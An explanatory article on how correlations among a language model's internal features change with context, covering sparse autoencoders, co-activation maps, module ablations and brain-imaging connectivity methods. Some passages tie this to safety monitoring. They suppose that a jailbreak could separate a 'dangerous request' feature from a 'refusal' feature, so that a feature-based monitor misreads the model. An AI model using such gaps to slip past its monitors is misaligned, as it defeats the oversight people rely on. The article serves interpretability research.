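# How correlations among a neural network's internal features change with context

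## What a shift in feature correlations means

Large language models turn text into long lists of numbers. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer these models, usually describe the numbers in terms of features. A feature is a direction in a model's internal activity that researchers read as standing for one concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge or the Portuguese language. Most studies examine features one at a time. Feature correlations describe pairs and groups of features. Some features tend to be active together, some rarely are, and most have little to do with each other. Whether this pattern changes with context is a separate question from what each feature stands for. Context means everything in the input around the token or request under study, including its framing, any persona the prompt assigns, the earlier conversation and the kind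 of text.

### From text to features

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. Each token becomes a vector (a list of numbers) that passes through a stack of layers. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) describes the starting vector as free of context. Apart from information about position, "bank" starts with the same vector in a passage about rivers as in one about loans.

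Each layer then adds to the vector in two ways. Many attention heads, working in parallel, copy information from earlier tokens to the current one, so a nearby "mud" or "fish" can move "bank" towards its riverside meaning. A block of neurons called the multi-layer perceptron (MLP) processes each token's vector separately and adds the result to it. The running total is called the residual stream, which Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, compare to a shared memory. After the last layer, the model converts this total into a score for every possible next token. The weights are set during training and do not change while the model reads, so if the same token at the same position produces different activity in two contexts, the attention heads must have brought in the difference.

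Reading this activity neuron by neuron works badly because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a model stores more features than it has neurons by giving them slightly overlapping directions. Beckmann and Queloz point out that this overlap causes interference. If the directions for features A and B are not at right angles, activity along A also registers faintly along B. Two features can therefore seem to be active together even when only one of them is present in the text.

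A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small separate network that tries to pull the overlapping features apart. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, trained SAEs on two small models, the smaller of which has a residual stream of 512 numbers per token. An SAE's encoder turns the activation vector $x$ into a longer vector $f$ of feature activations, and its decoder rebuilds $x$ from $f$. In the notation of Wong, Sajjad and Siddique (2026), in *LangFIR*, with slight simplification:

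$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{dec}\,f + b_{dec}$$

For each feature, the encoder takes a weighted sum of the entries of $x$ and adds an offset; ReLU then replaces any negative result with zero. The decoder holds one direction per feature, the columns of $W_{dec}$. It multiplies each direction by that feature's activation and adds up the results. Training minimises

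$$\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert_2^2 + \alpha\,\lVert f\rVert_1$$

The squared error rewards an accurate copy of $x$. The sparsity penalty, a constant $\alpha$ times the sum of the feature activations, discourages the use of many features at once, so a trained SAE describes each token with only a few. Cunningham and colleagues fixed the length of every feature direction. Otherwise, training could lower the penalty by shrinking the activations and lengthening the directions, without using fewer features. Later designs enforce sparsity differently. A Top-K SAE keeps only the K largest activations, and a JumpReLU SAE sets activations below a learned threshold to zero.

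In a 2024 summer research programme, Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom studied co-active features in GPT-2 Small, using dictionaries of up to 49,152 features. The number of active features per token levelled off at around 30.

Correlations among SAE features leave out whatever the SAE fails to reconstruct. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) cites a test in which researchers replaced activations in GPT-4 with reconstructions from an SAE with 16 million features. The model's predictions became about as poor as those of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power.

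### What a label leaves out

Researchers name a feature by looking at texts that activate it. Cunningham and colleagues automated this with a language model, which wrote a description from sample texts and then used it to predict the feature's activation on other texts. The feature's score was the correlation between predicted and actual activation. The first five features in one layer scored between −0.11 and 0.57. Even a perfect score would show only that a description predicts one feature's activation.

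Clarke and colleagues found a case in Google's small open model Gemma-2-2b where this is not enough. One feature fires on "some of" and another on "all of". Both fire on "many of". As the "some of" activation weakens and the "all of" activation strengthens, the matching text moves from "many of" towards "almost all of". A reader who had only the two labels would have no reason to expect the features to fire together on "many of". They also found features for different senses of "how", as in "how are you?" and "how tough this is", which fire together when the sense is ambiguous.

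Labels can also hide a correlation between concepts. *Broken Latents* describes a toy model with artificial data in which a child concept never occurs without its parent, as "elephant" never occurs without "animal". The SAE learned a feature that tracked the parent concept, but only when the child was absent. Someone who labelled that feature "animal" and counted how often it fired together with the elephant feature would wrongly conclude that the two concepts never occur together. So a correlation between two SAE features is not necessarily a correlation between the concepts on their labels.

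A feature's label also doesn't establish how the feature affects the output. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) reports steering experiments, in which researchers artificially change a feature's activation and observe the effect. SAE features generally affected many concepts when steered, even after training on data with a uniform distribution of concepts.

### Level, direction and correlation

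A level shift is a change between contexts in how often or how strongly a single feature is active. Wong and colleagues give a clear example from the model Llama 3.1 8B, where the top feature for Portuguese, German, Polish or Chinese is strongly active on text in that language and near zero on text in the others. Adding a single word to the context can also cause a level shift. *From Input to Output* (2026) describes a feature that stayed at zero across a whole list of test words and became active when the researchers added "Despite" to the context.

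*Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that adding context or wrapping the prompt in a new format changed the set of active features more than stray punctuation or word substitutions did. This measure tracks which features switch on or off, so it does not separate a change in features' activation levels from a change in how features combine.

A direction shift is a change in the direction of the model's activity that carries a concept. Cunningham and colleagues found a similar case, in which one feature fires only on apostrophes, but not on all of them. Separate features covered the apostrophes in words like "we'll" and in words like "don't". An SAE's dictionary is fixed once training ends, so a direction shift would look as if one feature had stopped firing and another had started. If the dictionary has no entry for the new direction, the concept would seem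 to vanish. To distinguish a direction shift from a level shift, a researcher has to estimate the concept's direction separately in each context and compare the estimates.

A correlation shift is a change in how strongly two features vary together, beyond what their individual activity levels would predict. This baseline is needed because two features that each fire more often will also fire together more often by chance. Neuroscientists study a similar quantity called functional connectivity, the statistical dependence between the activity of two brain regions over time. Functional connectivity does not show that one region acts on the other.

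### A worked example with the phi coefficient

Take an invented pair of features, one for chemistry and one for dialogue, and three contexts of 1,000 tokens each. Treat a feature as "on" for a token when its activation exceeds some threshold. Let $n_{11}$ be the number of tokens with both features on, $n_{10}$ and $n_{01}$ the numbers with only one on, and $n_{00}$ the number with neither. The phi coefficient is

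$$\varphi = \frac{n_{11}n_{00}-n_{10}n_{01}}{\sqrt{(n_{11}+n_{10})(n_{01}+n_{00})(n_{11}+n_{01})(n_{10}+n_{00})}}$$

This is the Pearson correlation applied to ones and zeros. It equals 1 when the two features are always on or off together, and 0 when they are on together exactly as often as they would be if they were independent.

| Context | Chemistry on | Dialogue on | Both on | Both on if independent | φ |
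|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 100 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| B | 100 | 100 | 60 | 10 | 0.56 |
| C | 200 | 200 | 40 | 40 | 0 |

In context A, each feature is on for a tenth of the tokens, so independence predicts that both are on for a hundredth of them, or 10 tokens. This matches the observed count, and the numerator is 10 × 810 − 90 × 90 = 0. In context B, each feature is on for as many tokens as before, but most of the chemistry now falls inside dialogue. The numerator becomes 60 × 860 − 40 × 40 = 50,000, the denominator is 90,000, and φ is about 0.56. The change from A to B is a correlation shift with no level shift, so anyone who tracked either feature alone would see no difference.

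Context C is a level shift. Each feature is on twice as often as in A, and the number of tokens with both on rises from 10 to 40. Independent features with these firing rates would also be on together for 40 tokens, so φ is still 0. A raw count of joint firing would make C look like a large change. The Jaccard similarity, which divides the number of tokens with both features on by the number with at least one on, would also rise, from 0.05 to 0.11.

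Phi has its own problems when features are rare. If two features are each on for 100 of 1,000 tokens but never on the same token, φ is only −0.11, close to the value of 0 for independent features. If one feature is on for 10 tokens and the other for 500, φ cannot exceed about 0.10, even when the rarer feature never fires without the more common one. When features are not independent, a change in how often they fire can therefore change φ by itself, which is one of several ways that false shifts arise. Phi also ignores how strongly features fire, so it would miss the balance between the two active features that determines the meaning in the "some of" and "all of" case.

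### Why the question matters, and the case for a fixed structure

Many feature maps come from ordinary text, but some of the situations that most concern safety researchers are unusual, such as jailbreaks (prompts written to get a model to do what it was trained to refuse), role-play, and prompts that look like a test. If features combine differently in those situations, the maps may be misleading there. For example, suppose a feature for dangerous requests nearly always fires together with a feature for refusal in ordinary conversation. If a jailbreak made them fire separately, a monitor built on that pairing would have the wrong baseline, even if each feature fired as often as before.

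The mismatch can start with the SAE's dictionary of features. Sharkey and colleagues cite a finding that SAEs trained on general pretraining text mostly lack good features for refusing harmful requests, while SAEs trained on chat-formatted text have them. If a feature is missing from the dictionary, a map built from that dictionary cannot show how the feature's correlations change.

Experiments also suggest that the same parts of a model can interact differently when only the task changes. In *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models*, Mohapatra and Bassett (2026) gave five open models identical facts about which of three points, A, B and C, have arrows between them. They asked either whether there was a path from A to C through B or whether there was a direct arrow from A to C. They then slightly changed the output of one attention head and measured the effect later in the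 model. In the smallest model, changing the question more than doubled one head's influence on a later head, from 0.0107 to 0.0238 in their standardised units.

In two larger models, researchers switched the task by editing an early internal vector, leaving the written prompt unchanged. They then predicted how a later attention head would respond to a change in an earlier one. Predictions fitted to the current condition had 53.6% less error than an average over both conditions in Gemma-2-9B, but only 5.0% less in Qwen3-14B. These results measure causal influence among a few selected heads, not correlations among features, and the difference between the two models is a reason not to expect the effect to be the same size everywhere.

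Their design holds the facts fixed and changes only the instruction, which mostly rules out differences in the text as the explanation for a correlation shift. In comparisons between different texts, chemistry and dialogue features may coincide more in spy novels than in textbooks simply because spy novels put chemistry into dialogue. That correlation shift would be real, but it would reflect the text rather than any difference in how the model processes it.

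Hoang, Chatterjee and Chakraborty (2026) note in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* that steering a feature can have different effects across prompts, or even work against the intended direction. This hints that a feature's effect may depend on which other features are active, but other causes could produce the same pattern.

The rival expectation is that correlations between features stay mostly fixed across contexts and only the features' activation levels change. The weights are the same in every context, and they constrain which parts of a model can vary together. *Transformer Connectomics* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) measured correlations among the 1,024 attention heads of Llama-3.1-8B over about 50,000 tokens of ordinary text, after removing the influence of the residual stream's overall size. In this model, groups of four heads share some of their weights.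 Correlations averaged 0.36 in magnitude within those groups and 0.18 between heads from different groups in the same layer. Part of the correlation pattern therefore reflects weight sharing, which is the same in every context. But the study used a single body of text, so it could not test whether the rest of the pattern changes with context.

The closest evidence for SAE features comes from *The Geometry of Concepts* (Li, Michaud and colleagues, 2024). They recorded which of some 16,000 features of Gemma-2-2b fired in the same 256-token blocks across 50,000 documents, and grouped the features by phi coefficient. The groups matched the geometry of the decoder directions, which is fixed after training, far better than chance. But the main division separated code and mathematics from English prose. If code features are all more active in code, they will fire in the same blocks of a mixed collection,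 however they correlate within code. The match is therefore good evidence for a stable broad layout, but weaker evidence that any given pair keeps its correlation across contexts.

Clarke and colleagues also report that most features in their data fired independently and only a small fraction formed clusters, which suggests there may be few strong correlations that could shift. If the structure is mostly fixed, comparing the same features in two contexts should reveal many pairs like A and C and few like A and B.

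## How maps of co-active features are built

A map of co-active features is a network whose points are units inside a model and whose links join units that tend to be active together. Researchers choose the units, record their activity over some text, score each pair, drop the weak links and then look for modules, which are groups of units more strongly linked to one another than to the rest. Every step involves a decision that changes the result, so researchers have to make the same decisions in both contexts to find out whether a map changes with context.

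### Units and windows

Neurons are the most obvious units to map, but a neuron that responds to several unrelated things picks up links from all of them. Attention heads are few enough to map completely. In *Transformer Connectomics*, Li and colleagues mapped the 144 heads of GPT-2 Small with methods from brain imaging, without suggesting that the model works like a brain. At each token, a head writes a vector to the residual stream, and they recorded only the vector's length. Length doesn't capture direction, so two heads that write in opposite directions on the same tokens can look closely linked.

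SAE features come closer to single concepts, but an SAE may have trouble with concepts that often occur together. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) reports that one SAE training method recovers all the true features only if a measure of their co-occurrence stays below $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of features. In a test on artificial data with $n = 256$, the SAE's neurons clearly matched the true features only below this limit, which is about 0.06. If ordinary SAEs behave similarly, the features with the strongest links on a map may be the least reliable.

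Researchers must next decide how close together two features have to fire to count as co-active. Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom required both to fire on the same token, and in GPT-2 Small they also ignored activations below 1.5 to reduce noise. In *The Geometry of Concepts*, Li and colleagues required only that both fire in the same block of 256 tokens. A feature for opening quotation marks and one for closing quotation marks never fire on the same token, but both fire in almost every block of dialogue. They would therefore look unrelated on a token map and closely linked on a block map.

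Winnicki, Gnanasekaran and Darve (2026), in *Domain-Filtered Knowledge Graphs from Sparse Autoencoder Features*, recorded feature activations on a biology textbook once and built maps from them using several window sizes. They counted a feature as present in a sentence if its strongest activation there passed a threshold set for that feature, and as present in a paragraph, subchapter or chapter if it was present in any sentence there. The maps best matched the book's division into chapters and subchapters when the window was a sentence or a paragraph. When the window is a whole chapter, features can count as co-active even if they fire many pages apart.

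Recording activations can also link features for reasons unrelated to meaning. In Gemma-2-2b, Clarke and colleagues found strong co-activation that came from the marker at the start of each text, so they left such special tokens out of their counts.

### Scoring a pair

For features that are simply on or off, a common score is the Jaccard similarity. In the notation of the phi coefficient, where $n_{11}$ counts the tokens (or blocks, or sentences) with both features on, it is

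$$J = \frac{n_{11}}{n_{11}+n_{10}+n_{01}}$$

The formula leaves out the cases where both features are off. This is convenient for SAE features, which are off most of the time, but it also means $J$ has no correction for chance. Two independent features get a $J$ of 0.82 if each is on for 90% of tokens, but only 0.005 if each is on for 1%. Jaccard similarity is also low when a rare feature fires only alongside a common one. If the rare feature is on for 10 tokens and the common one for 500, including those 10, $J$ is 0.02.

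The overlap coefficient avoids this last problem by dividing $n_{11}$ by the count of the rarer feature, which gives 1 in the same example. But a feature that is on for nearly every token then overlaps almost completely with every other feature. The simple matching coefficient is the share of tokens on which both features are on or both are off, so it gives 0.8 to two features that are each on for 100 of 1,000 tokens but never on together.

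*The Geometry of Concepts* compares these three scores with phi and with the Dice score, which ranks pairs in the same order as Jaccard. All five put features for code and mathematics into a group of their own, so the broadest division of the map did not depend on the score, although single links can. Phi gave the groups that best matched the directions of the features.

None of these scores uses the strength of activation. The Pearson correlation does. If $x_t$ and $y_t$ are the activations of two units on token $t$, and $\bar{x}$ and $\bar{y}$ are their averages, then

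$$r = \frac{\sum_t (x_t-\bar{x})(y_t-\bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum_t (x_t-\bar{x})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t (y_t-\bar{y})^2}}$$

The correlation $r$ ranges from −1 to 1. It measures only linear relationships, and a few very large activations can dominate it. Short texts are a particular problem for sparse features. If two features each fire on only one token of a prompt, and it is the same token, $r$ is exactly 1 however strongly each fires.

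Pearson correlation also stays high when two units merely follow a third, a problem that measures of conditional dependence try to solve. All attention heads in a layer read the same residual stream, so *Transformer Connectomics* first removes the part of each head's activity that the stream's size predicts. For head $i$, with output length $x_i(t)$ and stream size $s(t)$, this amounts to fitting

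$$x_i(t) = a_i + b_i\,s(t) + e_i(t)$$

and then correlating the remainders $e_i(t)$ in place of the original lengths. The correction deals with only one shared influence. Two heads that both respond to line breaks, for example, may still be correlated afterwards.

### From links to modules

Clarke and colleagues still found very many weak links after Jaccard scoring, so they searched for a cutoff that left no cluster with more than 200 features. Winnicki and colleagues kept each feature's strongest neighbours. In *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025) kept only links with a correlation above 0.9.

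A change of context would affect the map differently under these rules. If a jailbreak weakened every correlation by the same proportion, many links would disappear under a fixed cutoff. With a fixed number of neighbours per feature, the map would look the same, because the links would still rank in the same order.

The simplest way to find modules is to treat any features that links connect, directly or through other features, as one group. Clarke and Deng and their colleagues both did this. Its weakness is that one stray link can merge two otherwise separate groups. Modularity is less sensitive to single links, because it compares the total weight of links inside the modules with the weight expected by chance:

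$$Q(\gamma) = \sum_{c}\left[\frac{L_c}{m} - \gamma\left(\frac{K_c}{2m}\right)^2\right]$$

The sum runs over the modules. $L_c$ is the total weight of the links inside module $c$, and $m$ is the total weight of all links in the network. $K_c$ adds up the link weights of every unit in the module, so links inside the module count twice. The squared term is the share of link weight expected inside the module if units kept their total link weights but connected at random. Raising $\gamma$ favours smaller modules.

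Suppose six units form two triangles joined by one link, and every link has weight 1. There are seven links, three of them inside each triangle, so $m = 7$, and each triangle has $L_c = 3$ and $K_c = 7$. With $\gamma = 1$, treating each triangle as a module gives $Q = 2\,(3/7 - 1/4)$, or about 0.36. Putting all six units into one module gives $Q = 0$.

*Transformer Connectomics* uses the Louvain algorithm, which merges units step by step to raise $Q$. It sets negative correlations to zero because the algorithm cannot handle them, so two negatively correlated heads look the same as two unrelated heads. Li and colleagues tried 16 values of $\gamma$ between 0.5 and 2 and kept the division with the highest $Q$. Because raising $\gamma$ lowers $Q$ for any given division, this rule tends to select values near the low end of the range, which favour a few large modules.

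With other methods, the researcher chooses the number of modules. In *The Geometry of Concepts*, the split between code and English came from asking for two groups. Asking for three mainly divided the English features into one group for short messages and dialogue and another for long scientific papers.

The match between these groups and the directions of the features was 954 standard deviations above chance in a test that shuffled the group labels, and 74 in a test that replaced the feature directions with random ones. These figures rule out luck, but they don't measure how close the match is.

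| Map | Units | Active together within | Score | Groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, *The Geometry of Concepts* | SAE features in one layer | a block of 256 tokens | phi and four others | number set in advance |
| Clarke and colleagues | SAE features in one layer | a token | Jaccard | connected features above a cutoff |
| Deng and colleagues | SAE features in neighbouring layers | the tokens of one prompt | Pearson | connected features above 0.9 |
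| Winnicki and colleagues | selected SAE features in one layer | a sentence up to a chapter | Jaccard | strongest neighbours of each feature |
| Li and colleagues, *Transformer Connectomics* | attention heads in all layers | a token | Pearson after regression | modularity |

### Clusters above the chance level

Clarke and colleagues compared how often each pair of features fired together with the rate expected if the features were independent, the same baseline as in the chemistry and dialogue example. The observed rates were more spread out than this baseline, with many pairs firing together much less often and some more often. Only the small fraction of features that kept a link after the cutoff count as clustered.

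The seven SAEs used for one layer of GPT-2 Small had between 768 and 49,152 features. Larger SAEs had less co-activation per token and smaller clusters. The share of features in clusters also fell with SAE size, though it eventually levelled off. Cluster sizes are hard to compare because the cutoff depended on the SAE, but the rates of co-activation involve no such cutoff and also fell as SAE size increased.

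Clarke and colleagues suggest that small SAEs have room only for general features. A small SAE might describe a red circle with a "red" feature and a "circle" feature that fire together, while a larger one could have a single "red circle" feature. The researchers had not tested this directly. If this is right, SAEs of different sizes trained on the same model could give different correlations for the same text, so a comparison between contexts would have to use the same SAE.

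A cluster in the first layer of GPT-2 Small has seven features for the days of the week and an eighth that is linked to all of them. The eighth is a hub, a unit with unusually many links. The model has separate tokens for "Friday" with and without a space in front, and the hub fires alongside the "Friday" feature when there is no space. It does the same with the features for the other days. This role is visible only from the hub's links, because on its own it looks like a second "Tuesday" feature, firing most strongly on that word.

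Single labels are still useful in such cases. Each of the seven day-of-the-week features fires on one day and is easy to interpret alone, and Clarke and colleagues report that the same is true of most features inside clusters.

Clusters can also leave out features that seem to belong. The equivalent cluster for months has no feature for May, although the SAE contains one. In Gemma-2-2b, a cluster for number words covers "two" to "ten" but not "one". Yet the "one" feature is close to the direction that best identifies number words in general, closer than some features in the cluster. So features can have similar directions and meanings but rarely fire together.

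### Modules that change the answer

Deng and colleagues also tested whether their modules affect what the model does. They gave Gemma 2 2B prompts that combine a concept with a relation, such as "China" with "capital city". The tasks covered three facts about each of ten countries, translations of eleven English words into three languages, and five operations, such as forming the past tense, on eight verbs. A typical prompt gave three completed examples and ended with "The capital city of China is".

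At each layer they kept every feature that was among the five most active on at least one token of the prompt. They linked two features in neighbouring layers if their activations over the prompt's tokens had a Pearson correlation above 0.9. They then removed dense features, meaning those active on more than 1% of tokens in a large body of text according to the public feature catalogue Neuronpedia. Dense features fire in many unrelated contexts and could connect unrelated groups. The remaining connected groups are their modules.

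These prompts are only a few dozen tokens long, so two features that fire only on the same word easily pass the 0.9 cutoff. The residual stream carries information forward from layer to layer, so a link between neighbouring layers may join two versions of the same concept. Earlier work that linked features across GPT-2's layers found such continuity. In one case, a general "evidence" feature in an early layer had later counterparts that each covered only some contexts. Such cross-layer links are less informative about how different concepts combine than links within one layer.

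Deng and colleagues removed a module by setting its features to zero while the model ran, and measured how much the next-token probabilities changed. For most prompts, two or three modules had a much larger effect than the rest. With no module removed, the model gave "Beijing" a probability of 97% as the capital of China. With the China module removed, the top answers were capitals of other countries, with "Madrid" at 39%, "Warsaw" at 10% and "Rome" at 9.5%. With the capital-city module removed instead, the top three answers were "the", "China" and "Beijing", each at 12% or less.

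These examples look neater than a random sample would because, for the country task, the researchers chose modules partly by whether removing them changed the output in this predictable way. A stronger test used prompts with different wording and no completed examples. The researchers removed a module for something in the prompt and amplified another by raising its features by a proportion of the highest activation they had recorded. When the prompt asked for China's language, removing the China module and amplifying the Nigeria module gave "English" a probability of 71%. Amplifying the capital-city module in place of the language module gave "Beijing" a probability of 96%. The researchers could also swap the country and the relation together. The table gives the share of attempts that produced the intended answer.

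| What they swapped | Country facts | Word translation | Verb operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept only | 96% | 75% | 48% |
| Relation only | 93% | 98% | 23% |
| Both | 90% | 64% | 19% |

In the verb task, swapping in the relation for synonyms, antonyms or the past tense never worked, but swapping in the relation for a verb's first letter worked 81% of the time. In the other two tasks, feature labels were a poor guide to the modules. None of the modules from prompts about Spain contained a feature whose description mentioned Spain, and some modules for the word "beautiful" included features about Scotland. Searching the labels would therefore have missed modules that the researchers found through co-activation.

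Deng and colleagues call their modules context-consistent because the modules changed little from one short factual question to another. The main China module was identical whether the prompt asked about the capital or the currency, and the language modules from prompts about China and Nigeria differed by only a few links. The modules also worked on the reworded prompts. None of the prompts involved personas, long conversations or attempts to get around the model's training, so these results don't show that co-activation stays the same across contexts in general.

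For countries and translations, they also defined each concept's module as the part shared by its modules from different prompts. This leaves out anything that varied between prompts, so we can't tell from the high success rates how much the modules varied. For verbs, modules from individual prompts worked better than shared ones. The experiment is good evidence that some concepts have a stable core of features across similar questions, but it did not measure whether the links between those features changed in strength.

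### Average maps and maps of one subject

The attention-head map in *Transformer Connectomics* covers a much wider range of text. Li and colleagues ran 100,000 tokens from The Pile, a large mixed collection of documents, through GPT-2 Small. They compared the resulting modules with a circuit of 26 heads in seven roles that earlier researchers had found by experiment. This circuit lets the model complete, for example, "Mary and John went out, and John gave a book to" with "Mary".

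Their measure of agreement is 0 when two groupings are unrelated and 1 when they are identical. The trained model scored 0.41 with plain correlations and 0.37 after they removed the effect of the residual stream's size. A copy of the model with random weights scored 0.05. But shuffling the roles among the 26 heads gives about 0.17 on average, so the learned organisation accounts for less of the agreement than the comparison with random weights suggests. On a simpler measure, the share of heads in the main module for their role, the trained model scored 0.81 to 0.85, the random one 0.70 and the shuffled roles about 0.66.

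The agreement is still clearly above chance, so even general text partly reveals a circuit for such a specific task. Depth may explain some of the agreement, because heads in the same layer correlate strongly and heads with the same role in this circuit tend to sit at similar depths. The shuffling did not account for this.

The study also provides evidence on how far fixed weights determine which heads are active together. Li and colleagues used the weights alone to estimate how strongly each head could influence each later one, then compared these estimates with the measured correlations. Across all of GPT-2 Small, the two were almost unrelated, at −0.03, although they correlated at 0.20 within the middle layers and within the late layers. In Pythia-160M, which has the same number of layers and heads but was trained differently, the correlation was 0.40 in the early layers and about zero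 overall. By this measure, correlations between heads could still vary considerably with the input, but these maps cannot show whether they do because they average over all the text.

Such an average can hide a large shift in correlation between contexts. For example, two heads could correlate at 0.6 in code and −0.6 in prose but have a pooled correlation of zero, if there were equal amounts of code and prose and each head's activity had the same mean and spread in both. Clarke and colleagues and *The Geometry of Concepts* pool text in the same way to build their maps.

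Winnicki and colleagues came closer to mapping a single context by limiting their map to the textbook *Concepts of Biology*. They used textbooks on world history and geology to filter out general features. To be shortlisted, a feature had to be well represented in the biology book, more typical of it than of the other two, or concentrated in particular chapters or subchapters. An automated check of example sentences then removed features that did not fit the subject. On the resulting map, material from the same chapter lay close together. The selection partly favours this outcome, since features could be shortlisted for being concentrated in certain chapters.

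In Winnicki and colleagues' data, a feature labelled "yellow" was linked to one labelled "national park". The sentences in which both fired were mostly about Yellowstone, so the link reflected a place name rather than a colour. In a book about painting, the "yellow" feature would presumably be linked to other features. They did not test this, because they mapped only the biology book and used the history and geology books just to choose features.

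## Methods from brain imaging for changing connectivity

A map averaged over all text cannot show whether two features are linked more strongly in one context than in another. Neuroscientists have the same problem with maps of the brain and have developed several methods for measuring connectivity that changes over time or between tasks. *Questions and controversies in the study of time-varying functional connectivity* (Lurie, Kessler et al., 2020) sets out where 23 researchers with different views agree and disagree about these methods. To apply them to a language model, one replaces brain regions with features, time points with tokens, and the task with the framing of the prompt.

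### What a brain scanner records

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures nerve cell activity indirectly, through changes in the blood. Active brain tissue receives more oxygen-rich blood, which has slightly different magnetic properties that the scanner detects. This signal takes several seconds to rise and fall, so it blurs faster events. Researchers usually average the signal within each of a few hundred regions. A 15-minute scan from the Human Connectome Project, a large public collection, has one value per region every 0.72 seconds, or roughly 1,200 values for each region.

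Functional connectivity is usually the Pearson correlation between two regions' values over the whole scan, calculated in the same way as the correlation between two features over a set of tokens. For 333 regions, that gives 55,278 correlations. Using one number per pair assumes that the relationship stays the same throughout the scan.

### Finding changes over time

The most widely used way to drop that assumption is to compute the correlation in a short window that slides along the scan. If the window holds $w$ time points, the connectivity of regions $i$ and $j$ in the window starting at $t$ is

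$$r_{ij}(t) = \mathrm{corr}\big(x_i(t),\dots,x_i(t+w-1);\; x_j(t),\dots,x_j(t+w-1)\big)$$

Researchers compute one correlation matrix per time window. They often group similar matrices into a few clusters and treat each cluster as a "state" of the brain. They can then measure how long each state lasts and which state tends to follow it.

The difficulty with sliding-window correlation is choosing the window's length. Lurie and colleagues explain that a short window contains few data points, so the measured correlation fluctuates even when the true connectivity is constant. A long window misses brief changes. Earlier guidelines recommended windows of at least about a minute, but some later work supports shorter ones.

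Correlations within a short window are harder to estimate in a language model because its features are sparse. Suppose a feature fires on 1% of tokens, at random. It never fires in about 37% of 100-token windows, and its correlation with any other feature is undefined in those windows. In many others it fires only once, so the correlation depends largely on whether the other feature happens to fire on the same token.

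A hidden Markov model (HMM) needs no window. It assumes that at each moment the brain is in one of $K$ unobserved states, each with its own pattern of connectivity. If $y_t$ is the list of all regions' values at time $t$ and $q_t$ is the state, then

$$y_t \mid (q_t=k) \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\Sigma_k), \qquad P(q_t=k \mid q_{t-1}=j)=A_{jk}$$

In *Data and model considerations for estimating time-varying functional connectivity in fMRI*, Ahrends, Stevner and colleagues (2022) joined the scans of up to 200 people end to end and fitted a model with 12 states. The model estimates a covariance matrix $\Sigma_k$ for each state $k$, which describes how the brain regions vary together in that state. It also estimates the probability $A_{jk}$ of moving from state $j$ to state $k$, and the probability of each state at every time point.

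An HMM sometimes assigns a person's entire scan to one state and so detects no change. Ahrends and colleagues traced this to large differences between people, which can mask the changes within a scan, and to having too little data for the number of parameters in the model. Both problems would arise with language models. Given a mixed collection of documents, an HMM might use one state for code and another for novels, and detect no changes within either. A covariance matrix for 50 regions has 1,275 distinct entries, but one for 16,000 features has about 128 million, so researchers would have to pick a small set of features or compress the data first.

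Fixing the mean at zero in every state, as in the formula above, is meant to make the states reflect connectivity, but it can also make a change in the features' average activity look like a change in their correlation. If two features both become more active in some stretch of text, the average of their product rises, and the model can fit this as higher covariance.

Researchers can find co-activation patterns without computing correlations. They pick a region, take the moments when its activity is above a threshold, and cluster the whole-brain snapshots from those moments. The average of each cluster is a co-activation pattern. Lurie and colleagues report that these patterns are consistent across people, and that brief bursts of co-activation can account for some of the changes found with sliding windows.

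This method suits sparse features because it needs only the tokens on which a chosen feature fires. For example, a researcher could collect all tokens where a refusal feature fires strongly, then group them by which other features fire. But the method ignores the order of the tokens, and it doesn't estimate how often features would fire together by chance. Refusal and chemistry features will fire together more often in texts with more chemistry, even if the two features are independent.

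Change-point detection looks for the moment when the covariance changes. In the version by Kim, Jeong and Chung (2021), in *Dynamic Functional Connectivity Change-Point Detection With Random Matrix Theory Inference*, the null hypothesis is that the covariance matrix is the same at every time point, and the alternative is that it changes once. For each possible change point $t$, they compute a matrix $A_t$ that sums up how the regions vary together before $t$, and a matrix $B_t$ that does the same after it. They then calculate

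$$G_t = \lambda_{\max}\big[(A_t+B_t)^{-1}A_t\big]-\lambda_{\max}\big[(A_t+B_t)^{-1}B_t\big]$$

where $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest eigenvalue. For any weighted combination of regions, some share of its total variation falls before $t$. The first term is the largest such share for any combination, and the second is the equivalent for the time after $t$. After correcting both terms for a known bias in largest eigenvalues, they choose the $t$ with the largest $G_t^2$.

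In simulations with 200 time points and either 5 or 20 regions, the estimate fell within five time points of the true change in about 60% of runs. A rival method did much worse. But in several of these simulations, the variance of the noise in each region doubled or halved at the change point, while the correlations changed by 0.1 or less. The results therefore don't show that the method would detect a correlation shift without a change in variance.

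Change-point detection could help find the message in a long chatbot conversation where the pattern of co-activation changes. The method requires at least as many tokens on each side of the change as there are features, which again rules out using the whole dictionary. Each run looks for only one change, but researchers can split the text there and run the method again on each part.

### Comparing two conditions

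When the researcher decides which context the model sees, there is no need to search for the moment of change. Psychophysiological interaction (PPI), which dates from 1997, asks whether a task changes the relationship between a chosen "seed" region and another region. It does this by adding a product term to an ordinary regression. For features $i$ and $j$, the equivalent is

$$f_j = b_0 + b_1 f_i + b_2\,c + b_3\,f_i\,c + e$$

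where $f_i$ and $f_j$ are the activations on a token, $e$ is the error, and $c$ marks the context, for example 0 for an ordinary prompt and 1 for a jailbreak. When $c=0$, the slope of $f_j$ on $f_i$ is $b_1$. When $c=1$, it is $b_1+b_3$. So $b_3$ measures how much the slope changes between the two contexts, while $b_2$ captures a change in the level of $f_j$ that does not depend on $f_i$.

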